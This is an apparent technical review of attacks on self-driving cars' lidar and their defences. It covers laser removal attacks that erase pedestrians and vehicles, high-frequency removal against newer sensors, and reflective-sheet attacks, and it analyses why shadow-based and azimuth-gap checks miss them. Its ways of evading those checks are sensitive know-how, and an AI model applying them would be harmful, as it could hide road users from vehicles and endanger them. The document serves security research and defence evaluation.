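A ditch also leaves a gap in the point cloud, and roboticists were using such gaps to detect ditches long before anyone searched for hidden cars. The gap appears because a lidar above the road can measure very little of the ditch's surface. From KITTI's lidar height, a ray that just passes the near edge of a ditch 10 m away and 1 m wide hits the far wall only 17 cm below the road, and the lidar can't measure anything deeper.

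The ditch leaves a gap 1 m long in the road. An object about 16 cm high in the same place would cast a shadow of the same length, but it would also return points at the near end of the gap, where the ditch returns none.

In *Off-road obstacle classification and traversability analysis in the presence of negative obstacles*, Larson (2011) looks for these gaps by following the returns outward from the vehicle. A negative obstacle is a ditch, a drop or a steep downward slope. Let A and B be two successive returns, and let Δ be the vertical angle that should separate them. The program calculates the point C where a ray at an angle of γ·Δ above the ray to A would meet flat ground. If B is farther from A than C is, the gap may be a ditch.

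The factor γ sets how large a gap must be before the program flags it. With the geometry of KITTI's lidar, a return at 10 m should have a neighbour at about 10.5 m. If γ = 2, the program would flag the gap when the next return came from beyond 11 m. A larger γ would produce fewer false alarms but miss more narrow ditches.

Larson tested this rule together with a trained classifier in a simulated landscape, where the true positions of the ditches were known. With the larger of two simulated lidars, false alarms appeared beyond 16 m, probably because distant rays meet the ground at such a shallow angle that a slight bump creates a large gap. In a recorded example, a steep slope first returned no points, so the program would have classified it as a possible ditch. A later scan contained enough points to measure the slope. Some ambiguous gaps can therefore be resolved as the vehicle gets closer,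 if it is driving slowly enough to wait for a better view.

The program in *Automatic Navigation Map Generation for Mobile Robots in Urban Environments* (2024) instead fills the blind area with artificial points. It then runs its ordinary obstacle detection on the result, which reveals the drop as a change in height. To avoid treating every unmeasured patch as a hole, the program keeps a suspected drop only if it touches an area that the robot can't cross.

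Heckman, Lalonde and colleagues published the closest forerunner of the shadow search, *Potential Negative Obstacle Detection by Occlusion Labeling*, in 2007. Their program combines laser data into a three-dimensional map and classifies what it contains. It then works out which unmeasured regions lie behind known objects, and labels those regions according to their surroundings to identify possible ditches. They tested it on recordings from natural terrain and on board an experimental unmanned vehicle.

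Both programs check whether an object explains an empty region, but they use the result in opposite ways. The 2022 search reports an obstacle when it finds points in front of the region, and ignores the region when it finds none. Heckman and colleagues' program treats a region that no object explains as a possible hazard. This approach would produce more alarms on a wet city street, but it can respond to a danger that returns no points. If an attacker erases all of a car's returns, the car's shadow remains with nothing in front of it, and the 2022 search would ignore that shadow as it ignores a puddle. Later that year, Cao and colleagues extended the search to flag large empty regions that no detected object could explain.

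## 2022 to 2023: attacks that erase an obstacle's returns, and the checks they defeated

In October 2022, Cao and colleagues released *You Can't See Me*, which describes how to remove an obstacle's points from the point cloud. Like the Object Removal Attack of 2021, their Physical Removal Attack uses false laser pulses. But it places the false points less than a metre from the lidar instead of behind the obstacle, and the car's filters then delete them.

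### How the points disappear

The attack exploits two ordinary features of lidars. Most lidars keep only the strongest return from each pulse, so a strong false return replaces the obstacle's true one. Lidars also discard returns from closer than a minimum distance, because measurements near the housing can be inaccurate and because raindrops or the car's own roof would otherwise add stray points. If the false return seems to come from inside this distance, the lidar discards it too, leaving no point for that pulse.

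The sensor's firmware, the middleware that passes data between programs, and the self-driving system can each do this filtering, so a false point only has to be closer to the sensor than the largest of their three thresholds. For a VLP-16, the largest is 40 cm with Autoware and 90 cm with Apollo. Engineers could set the software thresholds to zero, but they usually can't change the firmware threshold, which Cao and colleagues found to be 40 cm on the VLP-16.

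An object 90 cm away returns a pulse after 6 nanoseconds. Light from an attacker several metres away takes longer than that to reach the lidar, so the attacker has to predict when the lidar will fire, as Shin and colleagues did in 2017. Apart from this timing, the attack needs little precision, because any distance below the threshold works, whereas a ghost's points must form a convincing pattern. The attacker doesn't need to know which detector the car uses, because the points are gone before the detector runs.

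Cao and colleagues' attack worked on the VLP-16 whether the lidar recorded the strongest return, the last return or both. They explain that their false pulses were so strong that the lidar registered nothing else on the attacked rays. Recording two returns per pulse can, however, protect a pedestrian from the Object Removal Attack.

Shin and colleagues had already made a metal plate disappear in 2017 by blinding the lidar. A statement from the University of Florida (2022), where some of the researchers behind the 2022 attack worked, was therefore a little generous in calling that attack the first time anyone had tricked a car's lidar into deleting data about obstacles. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in the work-in-progress paper *WIP*, also count the 2017 attack as a removal attack, but point out that it covered only 41 by 42 cm and lasted less than four seconds. The 2022 attack was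 much larger, and the attacker could choose which part of the scene to erase.

### How much of the scene the attack can erase

Indoors, with the lidar 2.5 m from the attacking device, Cao and colleagues could reliably erase every point within a horizontal angle of 45 degrees. The VLP-16 has 16 lasers and measures every 0.2 degrees, so it records 80 points per degree, or about 3,600 in that sector. The spoofing studies of 2020 and 2021 had assumed a limit of 200 points within 10 degrees.

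Sato and colleagues repeated the attack with their own equipment. They removed 96.9% of the points across 85.4 degrees on a VLP-16, and 82.9% across 73.2 degrees on the newer VLP-32c. The attack did not work on a more recent lidar that varies the timing of its pulses, because the attacker could not predict when it would fire.

In outdoor tests at distances of up to 10 m, Cao and colleagues erased fewer points as the distance grew. They also erased fewer in daylight than at night, possibly because sunlight contains infrared light at the lidar's wavelength.

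The width of the erased region at the obstacle is

w = 2d · sin(Δθ/2)

where d is the distance from the lidar to the obstacle and Δθ the angle of the erased sector. At 10 m, an angle of 8 degrees covers 2 × 10 × sin 4°, or about 1.4 m, which is plenty for a pedestrian. An angle of 24 degrees covers 4.2 m, about the length of a car seen from the side. A distant obstacle takes a smaller angle. To cover a pedestrian 0.6 m wide, the attacker needs 5.7 degrees at a distance of 6 m, but only 1.2 degrees at 28 m.

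To see how much a detector can lose before it fails, Cao and colleagues deleted points from KITTI scans around 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles, 6 to 28 m away. They widened the erased sector one degree at a time:

| Result | Pedestrians | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars' confidence falls below its threshold | 2° | 6° |
| Apollo's confidence falls below its threshold | 3° | 15° |
| Autoware's cluster has no points left | 8° | 23° |
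| All the object's points are gone | 8° | 24° |

Both neural detectors stopped detecting the pedestrians while many of their points remained. Autoware's clustering seems to fail only after more points are removed, but the comparison isn't fair because Cao and colleagues counted a success against Autoware only when the cluster was completely empty. A planner might ignore a cluster long before that.

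Cao and colleagues picked objects that Apollo detected with unusually high confidence, so typical pedestrians and cars would probably disappear at smaller angles than these figures suggest. However, when Apollo split the remaining points into several obstacles or merged them with a neighbouring one, they scored its confidence as zero. This may overstate the attack's effect, because a car might still have braked for such an obstacle.

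### Why adding a camera did not help

The attack doesn't affect cameras, so a system that combines a camera with a lidar still has a clear picture of the pedestrian. Cao and colleagues tested three such systems on the same 200 objects. Frustum-ConvNet uses the camera image to choose a region and then looks for lidar points in the frustum behind it. AVOD merges features from both sensors before it draws a box. Autoware's version runs a separate detector for each sensor and confirms an obstacle only if the two results overlap by at least 50%. These are the detection rates, in percent, at each system's default overlap threshold:

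| Object | Erased angle | Frustum-ConvNet | AVOD | Autoware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0° (no attack) | 73 | 80 | 63 |
| Pedestrian | 2° | 34 | 36 | 41 |
| Pedestrian | 4° | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Pedestrian | 8° | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Vehicle | 0° (no attack) | 72 | 82 | 44 |
| Vehicle | 6° | 37 | 43 | 15 |
| Vehicle | 15° | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Vehicle | 24° | 6 | 8 | 0 |

All three depend on the lidar to place an object in space, so the camera can't make up for missing points. Autoware's rule never confirms an obstacle that only the camera detects. A system that braked when either sensor detected a pedestrian would resist this attack better, but it would also brake for false detections from either one.

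The default thresholds somewhat overstate the loss of detections. When Cao and colleagues averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, Frustum-ConvNet still detected 29% of the vehicles at 24 degrees, compared with 78% without an attack, so it drew some boxes in roughly the right place. Autoware detected none at any threshold.

### Tests with real vehicles

Cao and colleagues first attacked a lidar on a parked car while a pedestrian crossed 4 m in front of it. For the roughly 17 seconds the pedestrian spent inside the erased sector, all of their points disappeared, and so did the cluster Autoware had formed from those points.

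A moving lidar is harder to attack because the beam has to stay on it. Cao and colleagues put a lidar on a small robot that moved towards a pedestrian and back at 0.1 m/s, and then on a car that drove at about 5 km/h towards a traffic cone, which replaced the pedestrian for safety. At least 90% of the obstacle's points vanished 95.9% of the time with the robot and 92.7% with the car. All of them vanished 85.4% of the time with the robot and 83.6% with the car. They attributed the failures to imprecise aiming.

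The car test shows that the attack can work on a moving vehicle, but it covers very little driving. According to Cao and colleagues' project page, the cone was between 5 and 3 m from the lidar, a distance the car covers in about a second and a half at 5 km/h. If the percentages they report for the car are shares of scans, they could come from as few as 55 scans, which is only a few seconds of data. A car moving that slowly can also stop almost at once. On a normal road, the attacker would have to hide the obstacle while the car was much farther from it, and keep the beam on a much faster target.

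### Crashes in a simulator

The researchers tested the effect on driving in LGSVL, an open-source simulator, with Apollo controlling the car. The car started 55 m from a pedestrian or a stopped vehicle on a crosswalk and accelerated to 32 km/h. Without an attack, it stopped more than 10 m short of the obstacle. When the attack erased a sector of 5 or 10 degrees, the car could keep its speed and crash, even if the obstacle was hidden for only 40% of the drive.

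The project page describes two crashes in which the attack covered 5 degrees and began when the car was 30 m from the obstacle. In one, a pedestrian reappeared at 8 m, and the car hit them at 26 km/h. In the other, a stopped vehicle reappeared at 17 m, and the car hit it at 16 km/h. The obstacles reappeared because the erased sector is narrower closer to the car. By the width formula, 5 degrees covers 2.6 m at 30 m, but only 1.5 m at 17 m and 0.7 m at 8 m, so a wide vehicle sticks out of the sector sooner than a pedestrian does.

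A car with speed v and deceleration a can stop in time only if the obstacle reappears at a distance of at least v²/(2a). (The paper has this inequality reversed.) If the simulated car was doing 32 km/h when the obstacles reappeared, its average deceleration over the remaining distance was about 1.7 m/s² in both crashes. Stopping within 8 m would have required 4.9 m/s², which an ordinary car can manage on dry asphalt. So the collisions also depended on how late or how gently Apollo braked, and a car with good emergency braking might have avoided both.

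A bigger weakness is that the simulated attacker, standing near the crosswalk, erased every point in the sector from as far as 50 m away, while the outdoor tests stopped at 10 m. Cao and colleagues also planned runs in which the attack began at 10 m, the only starting distance they had matched outdoors, but these were impossible because Apollo had already stopped by then. The simulation therefore shows what would happen if the attack worked at a longer range, which nobody had demonstrated in 2022.

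Cao and colleagues notified the lidar manufacturers and the developers of the driving systems. They attacked only one spinning lidar at a time and did not test solid-state sensors or cars with several lidars.

### Why the shadow search found nothing

CARLO, the 2020 defence that deletes ghosts, cannot restore a missing object, and it made the attack slightly easier. When a few of a pedestrian's points survived, PointPillars sometimes still detected the pedestrian, but CARLO misclassified this sparse object as a ghost and deleted it. The average angle needed to hide an object fell from 3.34 to 2.7 degrees for pedestrians and from 8.77 to 7.98 degrees for vehicles.

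The shadow search of 2022 was designed to find hidden objects, so it should have had a better chance. Cao and colleagues wrote their own version, which matched 92.9% of the objects in normal KITTI scenes to a shadow, compared with the 98.4% that Hau and Demetriou had reported. Cao's team then erased 40 pedestrians and 40 vehicles from the strip of road that the search covers. The search flagged none of these attacks and none of the normal scenes, so its true positive rate was 0% and its true negative rate was 100%.

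The search detects the void on the road, but it reports an obstacle only if it also finds points in front of the void, and removing all of the obstacle's points leaves none there.

Cao and colleagues tested the search only on cases where the attack removed all of the obstacle's points. In about a sixth of the car test, some of the cone's points remained. The search might still find the obstacle in such cases if enough of those points lie close together.

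If the search no longer required points, it could flag the void, but it still couldn't determine much about the obstacle. The attack erases the returns of every laser in the sector, so the road in front of the obstacle disappears along with the obstacle and its shadow, leaving an empty wedge that starts at the car. The shadow lies somewhere inside the wedge, but nothing marks where it begins, so the formula that calculates an object's height from its shadow's position and length can't be used. The wedge would look the same if the attacker had erased a stretch of empty road.

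An empty wedge is therefore evidence only that the lidar has no data in that direction. That is still a good reason to slow down, as it would be if part of the sensor had failed.

### Flagging voids that no object explains

Cao and colleagues' first defence, Fake Shadow Detection, adds a step to the shadow search. It takes the objects that Autoware finds by grouping points, works out the shadow each should cast, and subtracts these shadows from the empty regions in the scan. If more than about 15 cubic metres of empty space remain, it reports a removal attack.

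They tested it on the 80 attacked scenes and 80 normal ones. It missed 7 attacks (a true positive rate of 91.2%) and raised 14 false alarms (a true negative rate of 82.5%). With so few scenes, the real share of normal scenes that trigger a false alarm could plausibly be from 11% to 27%.

The researchers chose the 15-cubic-metre threshold from experiments with vehicles, and a narrow attack may stay below it. If the method examines a layer of road 0.3 m thick, like one row of Hau and Demetriou's cubes, the threshold corresponds to 50 square metres of road. To hide a pedestrian 0.6 m wide at a distance of 20 m, an attacker has to erase returns across an angle of 1.7 degrees. A wedge that narrow covers only about 13 square metres out to the end of the 30 m strip, or 4 cubic metres. A real attacker might not be able to aim precisely enough to erase so little, but the threshold alone would not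 stop one who could.

Wet roads are a more common problem, because they return far fewer points than dry ones. The original search ignores a gap with no points in front of it, but Fake Shadow Detection counts every gap that it can't attribute to a detected object. The 82.5% figure comes from KITTI's dry roads, so Fake Shadow Detection would probably raise far more false alarms in rain.

As with the original search, an attacker could fill the void with false points. Equipment that can erase 3,600 points produces far more false returns than the 200 that earlier studies assumed. But filling a void is much harder than creating one, because every false point has to appear at a believable distance on the road.

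Fake Shadow Detection also adds a step to a search that was already too slow for driving. Cao and colleagues don't report its running time, but they acknowledge that the calculations limit its use in a moving car.

### Looking for directions with no points

Their second reply does not use shadows. It calculates the azimuth of every point, which is its horizontal angle around the lidar:

φ = atan2(y, x)

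For example, a point 10 m ahead and 1 m to the left has an azimuth of 5.7 degrees. The program sorts the points' azimuths and flags the scan if two neighbouring ones are more than 1 degree apart.

A real obstacle should hardly ever trigger this azimuth check. A parked car may cast a long shadow, but the car and the road in front of it still return points in that direction. On KITTI's lidar, a 1-degree gap means that about 700 pulses all failed to produce a point, which is very unlikely on an ordinary street.

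For the same reason, the check should work better in rain than Fake Shadow Detection. The lowest lasers on KITTI's lidar meet the road less than 4 m away and at a fairly steep angle, where a film of water reflects only about 9% of the light. These pulses should still return from a wet road when the more distant rings disappear. Cao and colleagues did not test this.

The check flagged all 3,000 synthetic attacks with angles from 1 to 22 degrees. This is weak evidence, because the researchers made the attacks by deleting every point in a sector, which creates the gap that the check detects. In their more convincing test, on recordings from a real VLP-16, the check flagged all 611 attacked scans and none of the 75 normal ones. On about 7,480 normal KITTI scenes, it had a true negative rate of 99.98%, which means one or two false alarms. It took 7.9 milliseconds per scan on a server processor,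 well within the 100 milliseconds between scans.

### False alarms at ten scans a second

Both true negative rates look high, but a lidar that turns ten times a second gives a check 36,000 chances an hour to be wrong. If each scan is an independent trial, the number of false alarms per second is

10 · (1 − true negative rate)

Fake Shadow Detection would raise 10 × 0.175 = 1.75 false alarms a second, or 6,300 in an hour of driving. The azimuth check would raise 10 × 0.0002 = 0.002 a second, or about seven an hour.

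Real scans are not independent, because a street changes little in a tenth of a second. One false alarm will probably be followed by several more, then a long stretch with none. The hourly averages could still be right, but all seven alarms might come from one unusual junction. The azimuth check's rate is also based on only one or two scenes, too few for a reliable estimate.

A car that got 1.75 false alarms a second would have to ignore nearly all of them, and it would then ignore a real attack too. One false alarm every eight minutes is manageable if the car responds by slowing down a little and checking its other sensors, but it is too many if the car responds with emergency braking. Removal attacks are presumably very rare, so almost every alarm would be false even with the better check.

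### What the azimuth check misses

Cao and colleagues state that the azimuth check fails against ghosts and the Object Removal Attack, since both leave points in every direction. Shaped objects evade the check for the same reason. A removal attack narrower than 1 degree would also evade it. By the width formula, such an attack could hide a pedestrian 0.6 m wide at any distance beyond about 34 m. In 2022 this was mostly a theoretical concern, because Cao and colleagues considered 1 degree the smallest angle an attacker could achieve.

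The check also works only if the sector is almost empty of points. A single point in each degree closes the gap, so about eight surviving points, on the obstacle or elsewhere in the sector, could conceal an attack 8 degrees wide. If an attacker erased only the rays that hit a pedestrian and left the lowest lasers alone, points would remain on the road in front of the pedestrian and there would be no gap in azimuth. Fake Shadow Detection could still flag the void left by the missing points if it was large enough.

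Points may often survive even without such care. When Sato and colleagues attacked a VLP-16 and removed 96.9% of the points, an average of 2.5 points per degree remained. If spread evenly, these would break up most of the gaps. But all 611 scans that Cao and colleagues attacked contained a gap, so the surviving points in their recordings were probably mainly near the edges of the sector, where the beam is weakest.

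Sato and colleagues also introduced a removal attack that does not need to predict the lidar's pulses and leaves scattered points throughout the erased area. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes the result as close to random noise. *ATLAS* (2026), a set of benchmark tests for lidar attacks, removes each point in the attacked sector with only a certain probability.

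## 2023 to 2026: newer lidars, greater range and incomplete removal

Most of the laser attacks up to 2022 worked on one sensor, the VLP-16, from 10 m away or less. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) studied nine lidars, six of them newer models. They found that an attacker could control the VLP-16 far better than anyone had shown before. Newer lidars prevented most of this control, but an attack could still make many of them lose an obstacle's returns.

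Sato's team placed about 6,500 false points on a VLP-16 across 84 degrees, from 10 m away, outdoors and in daylight. Cao and colleagues' attack had weakened sharply with distance and in daylight. Sato's team saw much less of this and suspect that the earlier laser beam spread out too much. They also measured how accurately an attacker can draw a chosen shape with false points, which researchers had assumed was possible in earlier ghost attacks. The points missed their intended distance by about 10 cm within one scan, and the whole shape shifted by about 35 cm from scan to scan.

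PLA-LiDAR, which Jin and colleagues published in 2023, uses the same kind of control. According to *Navigating Threats*, it can place thousands of false points in the right shape and position to create or hide an object. Its range was 15 m, and the attackers aimed by hand.

### Random timing and coded pulses

To put a false point at a chosen distance, an attacker has to know when the lidar will fire. Many newer lidars randomly vary the time between pulses, mainly to avoid interfering with other lidars nearby. If the attacker's prediction is off by 10 nanoseconds, the false point is off by 1.5 m. Sato and colleagues measured the variation and calculated typical errors of 1.5 m for the Robosense Helios, 26 m for the Livox Horizon and 110 m for the Leddar Pixell. Errors of that size scatter the points of a false car into a cloud.

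Some lidars also code their pulses. The Hesai XT32 appears to send two pulses per measurement and vary the interval between them, accepting a reflection only if the interval matches. Random false pulses sometimes match, and they produced 113 false points this way. A more complex code would need more pulses and so more light, which eye-safety limits restrict.

The older VLP-32c has neither feature, but it fires two lasers at once, so false points appear in pairs at the same distance. The VLP-16 was therefore the only lidar in the tests on which an attacker could draw a chosen shape. In *MirrorGuard*, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) also consider synchronised injection impractical on lidars with random timing and coded pulses.

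The Physical Removal Attack of 2022 fails on these lidars for the same reason. The XT32 also does not discard returns for being too close, although the driving software may still do so.

Both features protect the lidar only against false light. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) investigates electromagnetic interference, which can disturb the circuits that receive the laser light, the sensors that monitor the lidar and the parts that steer the beam. If such interference suppressed an obstacle's returns, a shadow check would have the same data missing as in a laser attack, but random timing would not help against the interference.

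### Removing points without synchronisation

Sato and colleagues hide objects with a method they call high-frequency removal. The attacker sends pulses so often that at least one reaches the lidar during almost every measurement, regardless of when the measurement starts. A strong enough false pulse replaces the true return, and the lidar records a point at the distance implied by the false pulse's arrival time. An attacker who only wants to hide an object doesn't need to control where these false points appear.

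They model the result as follows. A true point at distance r and azimuth φ ends up at distance

r′ = ξ with probability p(φ), and r′ = r otherwise

where ξ is a random distance between zero and a limit that depends on the spacing of the false pulses. The point stays on its original ray. The lidar then discards it if ξ is below its minimum distance or beyond its range. In the middle of the attacked sector p is close to 1, and it falls towards the sides.

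"Removed" therefore has a different meaning here than in the 2022 attack. The true point is gone, but in most cases a false one has replaced it somewhere else along the ray. These are the measured results for six lidars:

| Lidar | Protection | True points removed | Attacked sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 78% | 86° |
| VLP-32c | None | 72% | 76° |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 80% | 82° |
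| Intel L515 | Random timing | 91% | 70° |
| Robosense Helios | Random timing | 25% | 103° |
| Hesai XT32 | Coded pulses | 2% | 34° |

The figure for the Helios is low mainly because that lidar has an unusually tall field of view. In the central part of that field, where cars and pedestrians appear, the attack removed about as many points as it did on the other sensors. In a test with real vehicles, five cars disappeared from the output of Apollo's detector for more than ten seconds.

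Pulse coding protects much better against hiding than against ghost attacks. In simulated scenes with a car up to 14 m ahead, the XT32's coding lowered the average success of removal by 63% compared with the VLP-16, but lowered the average success of ghost attacks by only 3%. About 100 false points still get through, which is enough for many detectors to report a car, while a real car that loses 100 points still has many left.

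### Sixty kilometres an hour, from 110 metres

The 2022 road test covered a few metres at walking pace. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attacked the lidar of a human-driven car as it approached their roadside equipment at up to 60 km/h, starting when it was about 110 m away. A pedestrian stood beside the lane. The team combined the scans from four runs at each speed.

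The researchers used the Livox Horizon, which has random timing, and the Hesai AT128, which has coded pulses. For the AT128, they developed a version of the attack that sends pulses densely enough to match the code by chance, but only across a narrow sector. In stationary tests on a sector 20 degrees wide, it removed all the points from the AT128 and 96% from the XT32. The share removed from the XT32 fell to 58% at 40 degrees and 38% at 60 degrees.

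The paper lists how often the detector missed the pedestrian under attack and how often it found the pedestrian without one. Converting the second figure into misses gives a fair comparison. These are the results at 60 km/h:

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, attacked | Horizon, no attack | AT128, attacked | AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
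| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |

With the Horizon, the detector always found the pedestrian between 20 and 30 m in normal runs but missed them in 96% of attacked scans. The paper gives a braking distance of 20 m at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. At that speed the car covers almost 17 m in a second, so a system that needs half a second to respond could not stop for someone first detected at 20 m.

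The evidence that the attack works on the AT128 is good only at longer distances. From 20 to 30 m, the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without the attack as with it. Sato and colleagues attribute the weaker results at close range mainly to scans in which their equipment failed to pick up the lidar's light and so did not start the attack.

At 60 km/h and between 10 and 20 m, the attack on the Horizon removed 93% of the pedestrian's points, but the detector still found the pedestrian in 15% of scans. The researchers estimate that an attacker has to remove at least 95% of the points to fool the detector completely.

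They also tested the effect on a small automated vehicle running Autoware. It normally stopped 7 m short of an inflatable mock car, but drove into it under attack. The vehicle was travelling at only 5 km/h, and its lidar, a VLP-32c, has neither random timing nor coded pulses. No experiment has yet combined high speed, a newer lidar and a self-driving vehicle.

### What thinned returns do to the checks

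The azimuth check of 2022 flags a scan if its points leave a gap of more than 1 degree in azimuth. High-frequency removal moves points along their rays, which leaves their azimuth unchanged, so the check should not flag the scan. The scan may even contain more points than usual, because rays into the open sky also get false returns.

The check could also miss an attack that leaves no false points. Suppose that an attacker removes returns across 20 degrees and that 5% of them survive at random. KITTI's lidar records about 120,000 points per scan, or 333 per degree, so about 17 would remain in each degree. The chance that a given degree loses every point is

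0.95³³³ ≈ 0.00000004

and the check would practically never raise an alarm. A VLP-16 sends only 80 pulses per degree, so about four returns would survive in each. The chance for a given degree rises to 1.7%, and with so many places in the sector where a gap could begin, roughly two scans out of three would contain one. A lidar with more lasers thus makes this check easier to evade. In practice the survivors are concentrated towards the sides of the sector, where the attack is weaker, which helps the check.

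The empty-cell search of 2022 has a different problem, because it would mark most of the road in the sector as possible shadow. Based on counts by Hau and colleagues, a 0.3 m wide square of road 10 to 15 m away holds about 6.5 points on average. If each point has a 5% chance of surviving, about 72% of the squares are empty, even if the points were evenly spread to begin with. At the same distance, about 10 of a pedestrian's 207 points remain, and whether DBSCAN groups so few depends on its settings.

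Fake Shadow Detection, the extension by Cao and colleagues, measures how much empty space no detected object accounts for. It must already ignore most of the gaps between the lidar's rings, or it would have flagged nearly every normal scene. If it also ignores the scattered holes in a road whose points have been thinned, it may miss the attack. Nobody appears to have tested it on such data.

The shadow remains when the returns are thinned. For example, a pedestrian 0.6 m wide and 12 m away hides a strip of road that would otherwise return about 480 points out to a distance of 25 m. If 5% of returns survive, an unobstructed strip of the same size keeps about 24 real points, while the strip behind the pedestrian has none. If high-frequency removal scatters the other points evenly over 100 m, about 15 false ones should land close to the road in each strip. The program would then have to tell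 a strip with about 15 points from neighbouring strips with about 39, which seems feasible, especially over several scans. If only 1% survived, the difference would shrink to 15 points against 20, and chance alone could easily produce it in a single scan.

The false points are easier to recognise than the shadow. A ray that should meet the road at 12 m leaves the lidar 1.73 m above the road. If its false point is placed at a random distance of up to 100 m, the point has an 88% chance of lying beyond 12 m, which puts it under the road, and a 10% chance of being more than 0.3 m above the road. A scan with hundreds of points under a flat road is clearly abnormal.

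This supports Sato and colleagues' view that software should be able to detect the random pattern, for example by measuring its disorder. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*, however, states that false points are statistically indistinguishable from real ones in the point cloud alone. That may be true of any single point, but it's hard to reconcile with the geometry of a whole sector. Detecting the attack is also easier than recovering the scene. An alarm would indicate that data from the affected sector are unreliable, and Sato's team suggest slowing down as a simple response.

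### Shadow-Catcher with thousands of false points

Shadow-Catcher's range of 10 m combines figures from two different lidars. Sun and colleagues measured the limit of 200 false points on a VLP-16, but the number of points an object returns came from KITTI's 64-laser lidar. The VLP-16's rays are about 4.7 times as far apart vertically and 2.2 times as far apart horizontally, so a car that returns about 2,000 points in KITTI would return about 200 with the VLP-16.

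A ghost's shadow is more complete when the attacker controls a larger share of the rays. In 2020, the attack covered only 10 degrees. By 2023, Sato and colleagues could replace more than 90% of the points across about 80 degrees in most of their tests. Every replaced point removes a true return from the road behind the ghost, so the ghost can have a nearly complete shadow at any distance. On a VLP-16, an empty shadow is therefore no longer good evidence at any range that an object is real.

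Attackers can also place this larger number of false points farther from the car. In the 2025 tests at 60 km/h, they added an average of about 1,000 false points to a VLP-32c's point cloud when the car was 20 to 30 m from a ghost wall. The ghosts in Shadow-Catcher's tests were much closer.

Shadow-Catcher's check may still be useful on lidars with random timing. The errors in distance scatter a ghost's points over several metres or more, but some detectors report a car anyway. In simulation, a PointPillars network trained on the nuScenes dataset did so every time, while one trained on Waymo's data did so 16% of the time on average. Many of the scattered points would lie behind the reported car, inside its expected shadow, where Shadow-Catcher checks for points. Catching the ghost would then depend mostly on the random timing, which prevents the attacker from keeping the shadow empty.

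Invalidation attacks, which put false points into a real object's shadow, should also be reassessed, because Hau and colleagues tested their classifier against at most 200 such points. When an attacker moves thousands of points, the loss of the object's own returns matters more than the classifier's response. Moving 2,000 points into the shadow of a car 5 to 10 m away in KITTI leaves almost none on the car, so the detector will probably miss it, and Shadow-Catcher will then not examine it.

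### Attacking only the rays that matter most

The attacks above treat every ray in a sector the same way. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, from June 2026, selects the rays the detector depends on most. The work is entirely digital and uses recorded scenes from KITTI and nuScenes.

The method shifts an object's points in 25 small steps and calculates how strongly each point affects the detector's output. It adds up the results over many scenes to produce one map for all cars and another for all pedestrians. For cars, the most important areas are mostly along the edges of the bounding box. To attack a particular object, the method divides it into frustums 1 degree wide, ranks them with the map, and moves or deletes the points in the highest-ranked ones. Moving the points works about as well as deleting them.

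With 20 frustums, the attack hid 96.6% of cars 5 to 8 m away in nuScenes. Simulated versions of high-frequency removal and the 2022 removal attack, limited to the same number of frustums, hid 78% and 73%. Three frustums hid 97% of pedestrians, compared with about 74% for the other two attacks. However, three frustums span three degrees, which is most of a pedestrian's width at 10 m, where a person 0.6 m wide spans 3.4 degrees. Beyond about 11.5 m, three frustums can cover the person completely.

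The selection also improves attacks that move individual points. With 1,200 points, an attack using it hid 91% of the cars in KITTI, more than 37 percentage points above the Object Removal Attack. It needed 600 points to match what the older attack achieved with 1,200, but that is still three times the 200 points that researchers assumed in 2021.

The paper assumes an attacker who sees only the detector's outputs, but calculating the maps requires access to a network's internals. The attacker could calculate them with a different network. With 30 frustums, a map made with PointPillars hid 94.8% of cars from another detector, SECOND.

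The paper's tests of defences are limited. One defence discards frustums at random to try to disrupt the attacker's selection. Dropping 10 of 30 frustums lowered the attack's success rate from 99% to 59%, but it would also discard much of the vehicle's own data. The paper discusses CARLO and Shadow-Catcher but doesn't test them, because both need a bounding box from the detector.

The researchers also rebuilt the shadow search of Hau and Demetriou and ran it on 7,481 normal KITTI scenes. It raised a false alarm in 4,561 of them, or 61%, often because it classified sparse background as shadows. Cao's version had flagged none of 80 normal scenes, and the original paper reported a false positive rate of 11.9%. These rates may not be directly comparable, since one scene can contain several obstacles, but the wide spread suggests that results depend heavily on how the program separates shadows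 from ordinary gaps. Soteris Demetriou co-authored both the original search and the 2026 paper, so the high rate is unlikely to be due to careless reimplementation by a competing group.

The 2026 paper did not run the search on attacked scenes. Its simulated attack changes only points on and around the object, so the road in front keeps its returns and the azimuth check would find no gap. If some of a nearby car's points also remain, a program that groups points without recognising objects could still find the car. The program would have much less data for finding a pedestrian if the attacker had changed all of the few rays that hit them.

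## 2024 to 2026: false shadows and mirrors

An attacker who uses false laser pulses has to keep a beam on a moving car, whereas a reflective surface misdirects the lidar's own light. Random timing and coded pulses don't protect against such surfaces, since every return comes from a pulse that the lidar sent. From 2024, researchers showed that reflective surfaces can also make shadows unreliable evidence of obstacles. A flat sheet can leave a void where no obstacle stands. An upright mirror can hide an obstacle without leaving a void, or create a ghost object with its own shadow.

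### A void on an empty road

Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2024) introduced the first of these attacks in *Poster: Shadow Hack*. A flat sheet on the road reflects the lidar's pulses away from the sensor, which leaves a hole in the measured road surface. Some 3D object detectors then falsely detect a car there.

This result conflicts with Hau and colleagues' statement in their Shadow-Catcher work that detectors learn from an object's points and ignore the empty space behind it. If every detector did this, removing road points would have no effect.

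Kobayashi and colleagues trace the effect to the labels in KITTI. The people who labelled its scenes could see the camera images, and they drew boxes around cars that the lidar had barely measured. Of 28,242 labelled cars, 332 contain no lidar points at all and 2,820 (10%) contain ten or fewer. A network trained on these labels can learn that a patch of road with no lidar points sometimes holds a car.

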